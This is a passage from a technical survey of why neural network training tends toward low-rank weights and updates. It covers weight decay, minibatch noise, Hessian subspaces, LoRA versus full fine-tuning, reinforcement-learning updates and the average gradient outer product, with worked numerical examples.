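W_T = (1 − 2ηλ)ⁿ W_{T−n} − η[G_{T−1} + (1 − 2ηλ)G_{T−2} + … + (1 − 2ηλ)ⁿ⁻¹G_{T−n}]

As n grows, the contribution of the old weights shrinks exponentially. The bracket contains n gradients of rank at most B each, so its rank is at most nB. If the overall size of the weights settles during training, the trained matrix is therefore close to a matrix of rank at most nB, whatever the data, starting weights or layer width.

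Whether this bound restricts anything depends on n. *the secret low rank bias of regularized sgd* (2026), an online walk-through of the argument, illustrates the effect with training runs whose settings include a learning rate of 0.5, a decay of 0.006 and a batch size of 8. With these three values together, each step erases 0.6 per cent of the old weights. Erasing 99 per cent takes 766 steps, and 766 gradients of rank 8 can add up to a rank of 6,128. The theorem's own formula, B ln(2/ε)/(2ηλ) with a tolerance ε of 0.01, gives about 7,060, because it leaves a margin for changes in the size of the weights. (The walk-through drops a factor of 2, so its formula gives about 1,500 steps and a rank of 12,300.)

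The network in these runs was ResNet-18, an image classifier with at most 512 output channels in any layer, so the rank of its weight matrices can't exceed 512 anyway. Convolutional layers make the bound looser still, because they reuse the same weights on many patches of an image, as transformers reuse theirs on every token. For a layer that covers all 1,024 pixel positions of a CIFAR image, the bound exceeds six million. Galanti and colleagues also cut the learning rate three times during training, apparently tenfold each time, and each cut makes the old weights decay ten times more slowly.

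The bound therefore doesn't restrict the rank of layers of ordinary size. Galanti and colleagues acknowledge that it is loose, but point out that it doesn't grow with the width of the network. To show that it can restrict the rank of very wide layers, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 10,000 units, using a batch size of 6, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.008. At a tolerance of 0.3, the bound limits the rank to about 7,100, which is below 10,000. But that tolerance is large, since it allows an error of 30 per cent of the matrix's size.

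The experiments are much stronger evidence for the predicted trends than the bound is. Galanti and colleagues measured the rank of a matrix by counting the singular values larger than a thousandth of the largest one. In ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the average rank across layers fell with smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay. The same trends appeared in fully connected networks, another convolutional network and a small vision transformer. Without weight decay, batch size and learning rate had little effect on the rank, so decay seems necessary for the effect, as the argument predicts.

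In each layer, the singular values split into a group of large values and a group of small ones, and the number in each group hardly depended on the batch size. Smaller batches made the large values larger and the small values smaller. The measured rank probably fell because weak directions dropped below the threshold, rather than because fewer gradients contributed to the matrix, which is the explanation in the proof.

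In the published version of *SGD with Weight Decay Secretly Minimizes the Ranks of Your Neural Networks*, Galanti, Siegel and colleagues (2025) describe the effect of lower rank on test performance as noticeable but marginal.

### Where weight decay leads

Weight decay also favours low rank for a reason unrelated to batches. Suppose a linear network with L layers has to multiply one direction by s. The sum of squared weights is smallest when each layer multiplies the direction by s^(1/L), which adds L·s^(2/L) to the sum. *Implicit Bias of SGD in L2-Regularized Linear DNNs* (Wang and Jacot, 2024) explains that penalising the squared weights is therefore equivalent to penalising the sum of these terms over all the singular values of the product of the layers' matrices.

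With two layers, a rank-one matrix with singular values 2 and 0 has the same weight decay penalty, 4, as a rank-two matrix with singular values 1 and 1. With four layers, the penalty is 5.7 for the rank-one matrix and 8 for the rank-two matrix. So the deeper the network, the more strongly weight decay favours a few large singular values over many small ones.

Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2026), in *Low-Rank Bias, Weight Decay, and Model Merging in Neural Networks*, study the stationary points of training with weight decay. At these points, weight decay balances the gradient of the loss, so each weight matrix is a multiple of its own gradient and has the same rank. In a deep linear network with one output, each gradient has rank at most one, so each weight matrix does too. By the same reasoning, with K outputs the rank is at most K. This bound is far tighter than nB, but it requires training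 to reach a stationary point.

For ReLU networks, they bound the ratio of a matrix's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared singular values) to its largest singular value. They call this ratio the stable rank, although it is the square root of the usual stable rank. At the best possible solution, unless all the weights are zero, the harmonic mean of the ratio across layers is at most 1/√λ. A common decay strength of λ = 0.0001 gives a limit of 100, or a usual stable rank of 10,000, which again doesn't restrict most layers. The bound is tighter when the training loss is low. With three layers and a loss of 0.01, the limit is about 15, or a usual stable rank of about 215.

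In the first version of the paper, Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025) tested this on a small network with two hidden layers of ten units each. The labels came from a rapidly oscillating function of one input direction, which is hard to learn. Stronger decay lowered the average rank across layers even when the network made many errors. Low rank after training with weight decay therefore doesn't show that the network has found the structure of the task.

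They also measured two older language models, GPT-J and Phi-2, with about 6 and 2.8 billion weights, and found ratios far below the dimensions of the matrices. This is weaker evidence of low rank than it seems, because the ratio can't exceed the square root of the dimension, which is 64 for a 4,096×4,096 matrix. A matrix of that size filled with independent random numbers from a normal distribution has full rank but a ratio of only about 32, so random matrices of the same shape are a better baseline than the dimension.

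A test with merged networks gives more direct evidence that decay erases the starting weights. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori trained two ReLU networks on different tasks, with one task's inputs perpendicular to the other's, then added the networks' weights. The merged network had a low loss on both tasks, but only after long training with sufficiently strong decay. Under these conditions, each network responds almost only to directions that occur in its own training data, so the two don't interfere. With weak decay, the remains of the random starting weights respond to the other task's inputs and raise the merged network's loss.

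### Keeping the directions that matter

A low rank is most useful if the remaining directions are the ones the correct output depends on. *Neural Networks Efficiently Learn Low-Dimensional Representations with SGD* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Park and colleagues, 2022) proves that this happens for a two-layer network with a fixed second layer, trained with weight decay on a fresh example at every step. The inputs have d independent, normally distributed coordinates, and the target is a multi-index function, which varies only along k directions of the input.

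The proof depends on a special property of normally distributed inputs. If the rows of U are the k target directions, the gradient averaged over all possible inputs, including the decay term, has the form

(H + λI)W + DU

The matrices H and D depend on the current weights. Multiplying W by H only mixes the weights of different units with one another, so it can't introduce a new input direction. The term DU adds nothing but target directions. The part of W that lies outside the target directions, W⊥, therefore changes according to

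W⊥ ← [I − η(H + λI)]W⊥

W⊥ shrinks to zero if the steps are small enough and λ is large enough to make all eigenvalues of H + λI positive. Using single examples instead of the full average adds noise to the steps, and W⊥ then shrinks in proportion to √(d/T) after T examples, relative to the size of the network. The first layer then has a rank of at most k, apart from a small remainder. In a simulation with 1,000 ReLU units and two input dimensions, the units' weights converged to the single target direction with weight decay but not without it.

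A network that finds the right directions needs less data. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove that a ReLU network can learn an increasing function of one input direction, such as x³, from a number of examples roughly proportional to the input dimension d. Kernel methods that treat all input directions alike need a number of examples that grows as a power of d, and that power increases with the degree of the polynomial being learned.

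The network loses nothing useful in this setting, because the coordinates are independent and the directions it discards contain no information about the target. The theorem doesn't apply to real inputs, which often have several directions that predict the same label. It also requires stronger weight decay than many networks use, and Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues leave the weak-decay case open.

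### Noise that removes directions

Small-batch noise can eliminate directions even when learning them would lower the loss. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) begins with arrangements of the weights that SGD can't leave. If all the weights into and out of a unit are zero, their gradients are also zero for any activation function that maps zero to zero. If two units in a layer have identical weights, they receive identical updates and stay identical. In both cases the layer has one fewer independent unit, which limits its rank.

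Noise can drive the weights towards such arrangements because the noise gets weaker as the weights get closer to them. For example, suppose a weight is multiplied at each step by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. Its expected value never changes. But one increase and one decrease together multiply the weight by 0.75, so after 100 steps a typical value is less than a millionth of the original. The average stays the same only because the weight grows very large in a few rare runs.

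In one dimension, Chen and colleagues prove that the weight collapses towards zero if

ℒ″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0

Here ℒ″(0) is the curvature of the loss at zero, and D is the strength of the noise, which is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. A negative curvature means the loss would fall if the weight moved away from zero. Even so, with enough noise SGD can settle at zero, where full-batch gradient descent would not stay.

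Noise changes the staged learning of linear networks described earlier. Chen and colleagues add noise of a particular form, with amplitude ζ, and show that at learning rate η, a direction of strength s collapses if s is below ηζ²/2. In the earlier example with strengths 4 and 1, if the threshold were 2, the network could learn the strong direction but not the weak one, however long it trained. Lowering the learning rate later would reduce the threshold, but the weak direction would then have to grow from an extremely small value.

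That delay may explain why keeping the learning rate high often helps even after the loss has stopped falling. Chen and colleagues tested the idea on two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. After training, many layers contained large clusters of units with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent units, as did training for longer at a high rate, which also improved test accuracy after they lowered the rate. Changing the batch size had mixed effects, although in theory smaller batches should strengthen the collapse. The evidence linking noise to rank is therefore stronger for the learning rate than for the batch size.

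With weight decay and at least three layers, a linear network can lose a direction for good. Take a single direction of strength s, and suppose each of three layers gives it the same weight w. Under gradient flow,

w′ = w²(s − w³) − 2λw

When w is small, the learning term shrinks like w² but the decay term only like w, so the decay term is larger. For s = 1 and λ = 0.1, any w below about 0.2 falls to zero. With two layers, the learning term is w(s − w²), and a small weight can recover if s > 2λ.

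Wang and Jacot prove a more general version of this for deep linear networks that fill in the missing entries of a matrix. SGD always has some chance of moving to a region of lower rank, and if the learning rate is small enough, it cannot return. The rank can drop when SGD happens to draw its training entries from only a few columns of the matrix for many steps in a row, while weight decay erases what the network has learned about the other columns.

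Wang and Jacot's experiments use a 2×2 matrix with the rows (1, ?) and (0.25, 1). Filling in the missing entry with 4 gives a matrix of rank one, but networks trained with little noise usually fill in a small number, which gives rank two. When Wang and Jacot trained a three-layer network with strong weight decay and a high learning rate, its rank dropped to one after about 2,000 steps. They also copied the network at different times and trained the copies with weaker decay and a lower learning rate, so that they could fit the known entries closely. Only the copies made after the drop recovered the missing 4. On a harder version, with 0.1 in place of 0.25, all five four-layer networks dropped to rank one within 5,000 steps, most of them noisy, but none of the five three-layer networks did.

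For the settings of the first experiment, the theorem's minimum probability for such a jump is only about one in 10¹⁵ over 50 steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the drop came so soon. The proof also assumes that SGD can draw the same entry repeatedly, whereas most training runs go through all the data before repeating anything. If training continued indefinitely under the theorem's conditions, the one-way rule would leave the network with a rank of at most one, even if the data required a higher rank.

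## How small the update subspace is in measured networks

Published measurements of how many directions training uses range from one to nearly all of them. The networks differ, and so do the quantities researchers measure. Some researchers report the exact rank of a weight change. Others report the share of its squared size that lies in a chosen set of directions, or add only part of the change to the original weights and test how well the resulting network performs. These measures can give very different results for the same weight change. The best-known early evidence for a tiny subspace came from the gradient instead of the weight change.

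### The most curved directions of the loss

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, compared the gradient with the curvature of the loss, which is described by the Hessian. For a network with p weights, the Hessian is the p × p matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the second derivative of the loss with respect to weights i and j. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along one of them. Earlier studies of classifiers had found about as many large eigenvalues as classes, with all the others much smaller.

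Let g be the gradient, and g_top its component in the span of the top k eigenvectors, where k is the number of classes. Gur-Ari and colleagues measured the share

f_top = ‖g_top‖² / ‖g‖²

One of their networks, which classified MNIST digits, had two hidden layers of 100 units and about 90,000 weights. With that many weights, a random direction would have only about 0.01 per cent of its squared length in ten given directions, but f_top rose close to 1 after a short period of training. The same happened in a small convolutional network and in ResNet-18, both trained on CIFAR-10. The top ten directions stayed largely the same over long stretches of training, while the next ten changed quickly.

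Gur-Ari and colleagues suggested that learning may happen mostly in this subspace. For a small learning rate η, one step along the gradient g lowers the loss by about η‖g‖². If nearly all of ‖g‖² comes from the top directions, dropping the rest of the gradient should make little difference.

Song, Ahn and Yun tested this prediction in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (2024). They trained an MLP on 5,000 MNIST digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a transformer on 1,000 sentences from SST-2, a collection of film reviews. They changed the training method once the top component made up 95 per cent of the gradient's length (about 90 per cent of its squared length). When they kept only the top component of each step, recomputing the top directions every time, the loss stopped falling and in the long run slowly rose. When they removed the top component instead,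 the loss fell about as fast as in ordinary training.

The networks still had plenty to learn when the method changed. The convolutional network's training accuracy was about 53 per cent, and the transformer's about 69 per cent.

### How a gradient can point away from learning

Song and colleagues explain the result with a loss that depends on just two weights:

L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²)

This is a valley with steep sides along x and a floor that slopes gently along y. To imitate minibatches, each step uses either L + 100xy or L − 100xy, chosen at random, so that the average is L. With a learning rate of 0.0001, one step is

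x ← 0.9x ∓ 0.01y, y ← 0.9999y ∓ 0.01x

Without the noise, x would nearly vanish within a hundred steps, while y would take about 7,000 steps to halve. With the noise, x keeps fluctuating at a typical size of about 2 per cent of y, which is enough for x to dominate the gradient. At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the gradient of L is (10, 0.5), so 99.75 per cent of its squared length lies along x. But x contributes only 0.05 of the 0.175 loss, and the other 0.125 can fall only if y moves.

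If training can change only x, the noise pushes x away from the valley floor as fast as the gradient pulls it back. The average step would lower the loss by the predicted η‖g‖², but the valley is so steep that the random part of the step raises the loss by the same amount. If training can change only y, it keeps moving down the valley.

If this explanation is right, the alignment should depend on noise, and in the experiments it did. When Song and colleagues switched from minibatches to the full data set at a small learning rate, the top component of the gradient almost vanished. It returned when they switched back. Yet the weights followed nearly the same path under both methods.

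A large learning rate can produce the same misleading alignment without minibatch noise. In the two-weight example, a full-batch step multiplies x by 1 − 1000η, so when η is above 2/1000, each step moves x to the other side of zero and farther from it. In real networks trained with full-batch steps, the largest curvature tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η, and the weights then oscillate across the valley. The top component again made up most of the gradient, but steps restricted to it stopped lowering the loss, while steps without it lowered the loss as well as full steps did.

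With momentum or Adam, the steps line up less with the top directions, and restricting them to those directions still stops the loss from falling. Song and colleagues suggest that these optimisers are fast partly because they enlarge the useful part of the gradient, which lies outside the top directions.

The most curved directions do affect training. Song and colleagues found that steps within them reduce the curvature, which rises faster without those steps. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations*, a 2026 conference paper, accepts that these steps barely lower the loss and derives how mini-batch noise affects the curvature. Adding the derived term to full-batch gradient descent brought its curvature closer to that of SGD.

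None of this rules out learning in some other small subspace. The 15 directions that sufficed to train ResNet8 came from the path of an earlier training run, not from the Hessian. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) chose directions by how strongly a small change in the starting weights affects the final ones. Training in about 750 directions where the effect is largest, or in about 1,000 where it is smallest, did little harm to the final test loss. In the remaining directions, training made no progress. (The paper calls those the "bulk", a name that Song and colleagues give to the less curved directions of the Hessian, where learning does happen.)

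### When low-rank adapters are enough

None of these experiments measured the rank of the change in individual weight matrices. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) tests that rank more directly. It replaces a frozen weight matrix W with

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

where B has r columns, A has r rows and α is a constant. Only A and B change during training, so the total change has rank at most r. B starts at zero, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged at first. For a 4,096×4,096 matrix and r = 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. If it performs as well as full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, then a low-rank change is sufficient for the task. Full fine-tuning may still make a high-rank one.

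In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on Llama-2-7B, a 2023 language model with seven billion weights. They trained it either on billions of tokens of ordinary code or mathematical web pages, or on a much smaller set of questions with answers. The table gives the best scores on short programming problems and grade-school mathematics.

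| Training data | LoRA, rank 256 (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| Mathematical web pages | 20.3 | 29.3 |
| Programming questions and answers | 49.8 | 49.7 |
| Mathematics questions and answers | 63.4 | 64.2 |

Rank 256 was high for LoRA, since most papers used ranks between 8 and 64. On the programming questions, rank 16 reached only 35.8 per cent and rank 64 reached 41.7 per cent after four passes through the data. For mathematics, rank 64 came close to full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues suggest that the mathematics questions, which are mostly in English, differ less from the model's original training data than code does.

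The amount of data matters as well as its subject. In *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025), John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines compared ranks from 1 to 512 on newer models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They searched for the best learning rate in each case, which was about ten times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning. On instruction and reasoning data, high-rank LoRA lowered the loss along almost the same curve as full fine-tuning. Lower ranks followed this curve at first and then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the earlier this happened, probably because a small adapter can't store all the information in the data.

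When LoRA does worse than full fine-tuning, the task doesn't necessarily need a higher-rank update. With large batches, LoRA did worse in some settings, and raising the rank didn't help. Thinking Machines attributes this to LoRA's use of a product of two matrices, BA, which trains differently from a single matrix. It also mattered which matrices had adapters. Rank-256 adapters on the attention matrices did worse than rank-128 adapters on the MLP layers, although both had about 250 million trainable parameters.

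*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that the two methods change the weights differently. When both reached nearly the same accuracy on the new task, LoRA usually preserved more of the model's earlier abilities, though with some settings it preserved less.

### The rank of full fine-tuning updates

Biderman and colleagues also measured the change that full fine-tuning makes, using the models they had trained on ordinary code. In one 4,096-wide attention matrix, it took about half of the singular directions to account for 90 per cent of the change's squared size. Across the model, the number of directions needed was already 10 to 100 times a typical LoRA rank after 250 million tokens, the earliest point they measured. This number grew with more training and was higher in MLP layers than in attention layers.

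For comparison, a large square matrix of independent, normally distributed random numbers reaches the same 90 per cent with about 51 per cent of its directions. By this measure, the change in that attention matrix is as spread out as random noise. Biderman and colleagues found a similar spectrum when they added a little random noise to a weight matrix.

A high-rank change may therefore combine a few useful directions with many that hardly matter. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that low-rank solutions may exist even if full fine-tuning doesn't find them. They also acknowledge that reconstructing a matrix may take more directions than doing the task. They did not measure the changes from question-and-answer training, where LoRA came closest to full fine-tuning.

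### Reinforcement learning: rank one or full rank?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own answers, using a score for each answer. In Thinking Machines' experiments on mathematics problems, LoRA matched full training even at rank 1, which allows one direction of change in each weight matrix. They had expected a low rank to suffice because this kind of training provides so little information. A score that only marks an answer right or wrong provides at most one bit, however long the answer, whereas supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate given texts, can provide information with every token. One of their runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, which provides at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for the whole model has about three million trainable numbers.

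This estimate shows that a rank-1 adapter has enough capacity, but it doesn't measure the change that full training makes. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) examined that change in eight language models in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*. They subtracted the original weights from the trained ones and kept only the largest singular component of each matrix's change. They then scaled this component up to the overall size of the full change and added it to the original weights.

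The resulting models were almost as accurate as the fully trained ones. Over a wider set of 13 models, the average was 99.17 per cent of the fully trained models' accuracy. Cai and colleagues describe this as recovering over 99 per cent of the performance gains, but the figure is a ratio of total accuracies, which include any accuracy the models had before training. One of their models scored 80.95 per cent on a set of mathematics problems after training, but it had already reached 70.25 per cent, or 87 per cent of its final accuracy, a tenth of the way through.

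The poker experiment gives a better idea of the gain. A model learned a simple card game by playing against itself. It won 3 per cent of test games against another language model after a twentieth of its training, and 65 per cent at the end. With only the rank-1 part of the final change to each matrix, it won 62 per cent. One direction per matrix therefore recovered about 95 per cent of the improvement since the early measurement, which is still a large share.

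The enlargement matters, though. A component that holds 4 per cent of the squared change has to be multiplied by five to match the full size. Accuracy rose quickly as Cai and colleagues increased the size of the component, and peaked at about 70 per cent of the full size. The experiment therefore shows that one direction is enough if it is made large enough, but not that the other directions do nothing in the trained model. Several of the next-largest components also improved reasoning substantially when Cai and colleagues tested them one at a time.

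After supervised fine-tuning or distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, models needed more components to recover their performance than after reinforcement learning, and the changes were 10 to 100 times larger. This is consistent with the argument about information, but the methods also differ in other ways, such as how far the training texts are from what the model would write itself.

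The rank-1 part also changed predictably. Cai and colleagues fitted a straight line relating its direction to accuracy during the first 40 per cent of training, then extrapolated. For one algorithm, this raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 46.3 to 53.3 per cent, compared with 53.4 per cent for full training. For two others, the extrapolated models scored about two percentage points below full training. The fit used accuracy on one of the six benchmarks, so that benchmark isn't an independent test.

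*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* seems to contradict all this. In four models trained with different algorithms, the weight updates had an average rank between 99.2 and 99.8 per cent of the maximum. The updates were also sparse. Across a larger group of models, reinforcement learning left between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged. The changed weights were spread over nearly all the matrices. Repeating the training with all the other weights frozen produced models that did as well as the originals or better.

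Both results can be true, because exact rank counts every nonzero singular value equally, however small. Rounding alone could turn a rank-1 change into a sparse, nearly full-rank one. The models in the sparsity study store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant digits of precision. Suppose training adds 0.00002 to every entry of a 1,000×1,000 matrix, a rank-1 change. After rounding, a weight of 0.003 changes but a weight of 0.02 does not. If the weights are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 70 per cent of them stay the same. Which ones change depends on their values, so the stored change has almost full rank. Its largest singular value is still about ten times the next, and the corresponding component closely matches the original rank-1 change. But this component accounts for only about 28 per cent of the squared change.

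This calculation shows only that the two findings are compatible. The sparsity study attributes the unchanged weights mainly to training on text close to what the model already writes. Training on such text is also a reason to expect small changes, which rounding can easily hide.

| Network and source | Quantity measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers (Gur-Ari and colleagues) | Share of the squared gradient in the top Hessian directions, one per class | Close to 1 |
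| Small classifiers (Song and colleagues) | Progress of training within those directions | None |
| Small MLPs with smooth activations (Xu and colleagues) | Share of the squared weight change in the block predicted from the start of training | Almost all |
| Llama-2-7B, trained on code (Biderman and colleagues) | Rank holding 90% of the squared change | About half the maximum in one matrix |
| Reinforcement learning with LoRA (Thinking Machines) | Rank that matches full training | 1 |
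| Full reinforcement learning (Cai and colleagues) | Rank that nearly recovers accuracy, after enlargement | 1 |
| Full reinforcement learning (*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*) | Exact rank | Over 99% of the maximum |

The number of directions a network needs seems to depend mostly on how much it still has to learn. The lowest ranks come from performance tests after reinforcement learning, which starts from a model that already has most of the abilities it needs. Other performance tests required higher ranks. The transformers that learned modular arithmetic from scratch often failed when only the 64 largest components of each matrix's change were kept, and a rank-256 adapter was not enough to learn ordinary code.

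## The average gradient outer product and its rank

The rank of a weight change doesn't tell us which directions of the input the trained network responds to, but the gradients of the network's output do. Take a model f with one output, and let ∇f(x) be the list of its derivatives with respect to the coordinates of the input x. The average gradient outer product over n data points is

AGOP = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

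For a model with d inputs, the average gradient outer product is a d×d matrix. Computing it requires inputs at which to evaluate the gradient, but no labels. The gradient is that of the model's output with respect to its inputs, not the loss gradient that gradient descent follows. However, *Faster Adaptive Optimization via Expected Gradient Outer Product Reparameterization* (2025) uses nearly the same term for outer products of the loss gradient.

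### Responses to a small push

Moving x a small distance ε along a unit vector z changes the output by about ε∇f(x)ᵀz. Without the factor ε, the average of the squared changes is

(1/n) Σᵢ (∇f(xᵢ)ᵀz)² = zᵀ AGOP z

Each eigenvalue is the mean squared slope of the output along its eigenvector. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is therefore the direction in which a small change in the input has the largest average effect on the output, as Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) note in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*. If an eigenvalue is zero, the slope in that direction is zero at every data point.

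For example, let f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂², with a third input x₃ that the function ignores. The gradient is (3, 2x₂, 0). At two data points with x₂ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the gradients are (3, 2, 0) and (3, −2, 0). The off-diagonal entries of their outer products, 6 and −6, cancel in the average, so the AGOP is diag(9, 4, 0) and has rank two. Increasing x₂ by 0.1 changes the output by 0.21 at the first point and by −0.19 at the second. The mean square of these changes is 0.0401, close to the value predicted from the AGOP, 0.1² × 4 = 0.04.

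Averaging the gradients would give (3, 0, 0), hiding the effect of x₂. The outer product avoids this because squared responses can't cancel. But if both data points had x₂ = 0, both gradients would be (3, 0, 0) and the AGOP would be diag(9, 0, 0), which has rank one even though the function still depends on x₂.

The diagonal entries are the model's mean squared responses to each coordinate, so for an image model they show which pixels affect the output most. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) trained a network to detect lipstick in photographs of faces, and the diagonal highlighted the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test image with those of one person lowered the network's 90.79 per cent accuracy by only 3.66 percentage points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22 points.

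### Several outputs and hidden layers

A model with c outputs has a gradient for each of them. Stacked as rows, these form the c×d Jacobian J(x), and the AGOP becomes

AGOP = (1/n) Σᵢ J(xᵢ)ᵀJ(xᵢ)

*Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) defines the average gradient outer product (AGOP) of a model with several outputs as the average of JᵀJ over the data, where J is the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the input. This equals the sum of the AGOPs of the separate outputs. For a linear model f(x) = Mx, the Jacobian is M everywhere, so the AGOP is MᵀM whatever the data. For a classifier, the AGOP depends on whether the outputs are probabilities or the raw scores behind them. A small change in the input hardly changes a probability that is already close to one, so examples classified with near certainty contribute almost nothing to an AGOP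 of probabilities.

Each data point contributes a matrix of rank at most c. With one output, the AGOP therefore has rank above one only if the gradient points in different directions at different data points, as in the example above.

A hidden layer and all later layers form a smaller network whose input is the hidden layer's input, h. The average gradient outer product for that layer uses the gradient of this smaller network with respect to h, so it has one row and one column for each entry of h.

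### The same matrix in statistics

Statisticians used gradient outer products to simplify regression problems long before the current work on neural networks. Suppose the expected value of a measurement is a multi-index function, f(x) = g(Vx), where V has only r rows. By the chain rule, ∇f(x) = Vᵀ∇g(Vx), so every gradient is a linear combination of the rows of V. Hristache, Juditsky and colleagues (2001) explain in *Structure Adaptive Approach for Dimension Reduction* that the first r eigenvectors of the averaged outer product therefore span the relevant directions.

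In practice f is unknown, so one has to estimate its gradients from noisy data. The usual method fits a plane to the data around each point, but in many dimensions few points are close together. To contain enough of them, a neighbourhood needs a radius of at least about n^(−1/d). With 10,000 points and 20 inputs that range from −1 to 1, this is 0.63, which is large relative to the range. Hristache and colleagues therefore start from rough gradients, use them to estimate the relevant directions, and then narrow the neighbourhoods along those directions and widen them along the others. Repeating this improves both estimates. They prove that the error in the estimated directions shrinks in proportion to 1/√n when there are at most three relevant directions. *Efficient Estimation of the Central Mean Subspace via Smoothed Gradient Outer Products* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) obtains the same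 rate for a broad class of input distributions by smoothing the gradients.

Trivedi, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *A Consistent Estimator of the Expected Gradient Outerproduct*, study the matrix

EGOP = E[∇f(X)∇f(X)ᵀ]

where f is the true function and the average runs over the whole distribution of inputs. They estimate it cheaply by smoothing the data, nudging each coordinate up and down, and recording the change in the smoothed output. This estimate is rough, but they prove that it converges to the EGOP as the data grow. They used it to give more weight to the influential directions when measuring distances between examples, which improved the predictions of nearest-neighbour methods.

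The EGOP of a multi-index function has rank at most r, and *TrIM* (2024) notes that under mild assumptions its columns span exactly the relevant subspace. The rank counts directions, so it can be smaller than the number of coordinates that matter. In *Feature learning as alignment*, Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024) trained a network on the target x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₄x₅ + x₅x₁, with independent, normally distributed inputs. The EGOP of this target has rank five, and the AGOP of the trained network resembled it. With four inputs, the same pattern would factor into (x₁ + x₃)(x₂ + x₄), which depends on all four coordinates but has an EGOP of rank two.

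The AGOP describes the model and the EGOP describes the target, so they agree only if the model has learned the target well enough. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) proves that they can differ almost completely. In its setting, the share of the AGOP's trace (the sum of its eigenvalues) in the target's directions tends to zero, even when the AGOP is averaged over all possible inputs instead of a finite sample.

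Engineers use the same matrix to simplify computer simulations, whose gradients they can often compute directly. Constantine, Dow and Wang (2013), in *Active subspace methods in theory and practice*, prove a bound that makes small eigenvalues meaningful. If one keeps the first k directions and replaces f with its average over the others, the mean squared error is at most

C(λ_{k+1} + … + λ_d)

where the λ's are the eigenvalues for the dropped directions and C depends only on the distribution of the inputs. If the inputs of 3x₁ + x₂² are independent standard normal variables, its EGOP is again diag(9, 4, 0) and C is 1. The best prediction without x₂ is 3x₁ + 1. Its mean squared error is 2, within the bound of 4.

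### The rank of the AGOP and the rank of the weights

In an ordinary layered network, the input affects the output only through z = W₁x, so f(x) = g(z) for some function g. The chain rule gives ∇f(x) = W₁ᵀ∇g(z), and therefore

AGOP = W₁ᵀKW₁, K = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇g(zᵢ)∇g(zᵢ)ᵀ

Here K is a matrix, not the number of outputs. Beaglehole and colleagues point out that K is itself an AGOP, taken with respect to the layer's output before the activation function. The same factorisation holds for every hidden layer, with that layer's weights and its own K. In convolutional and attention layers, K also averages over image patches or tokens.

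The rank of a product can't exceed the rank of any factor, so

rank(AGOP) ≤ rank(W₁)

This is a much weaker statement than the neural feature ansatz, the conjecture that W₁ᵀW₁ is itself proportional to a power of the AGOP.

The trained weights are W₁ = W₀ + ΔW, where W₀ contains the starting weights and ΔW the total change. If W₀ is zero, the rank of the AGOP is at most the rank of ΔW. If W₀ is small, this holds approximately. For example, if W₀ is 0.01 times the 3×3 identity matrix, training adds 1 to the top-left entry, and K is the identity, then the AGOP is diag(1.0201, 0.0001, 0.0001). Its exact rank is three, but the first direction accounts for 99.98 per cent of the trace. If W₀ is instead the identity, the same rank-one change gives diag(4, 1, 1), and the first direction accounts for only 67 per cent. So when the starting weights are large, a low-rank update implies little about the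 rank of the AGOP.

The inequality also doesn't work in reverse. As mentioned earlier, a first layer can have full rank while the later layers use only one of its outputs. In that case K has rank one. The AGOP can have rank one even when both W₁ and K have a higher rank, because the contributions of different units can cancel. Take four ReLU units with these weights:

| Unit | Input weights | Output weight |
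|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 2 | (−1, −1) | −1 |
| 3 | (1, −1) | 1 |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | −1 |

Units 1 and 2 together compute x₁ + x₂, and units 3 and 4 compute x₁ − x₂. The network outputs their sum, 2x₁. W₁ has rank two, and K has rank three if the data include all four combinations of active units. But the gradient is always (2, 0), so the AGOP is diag(4, 0), which has rank one.

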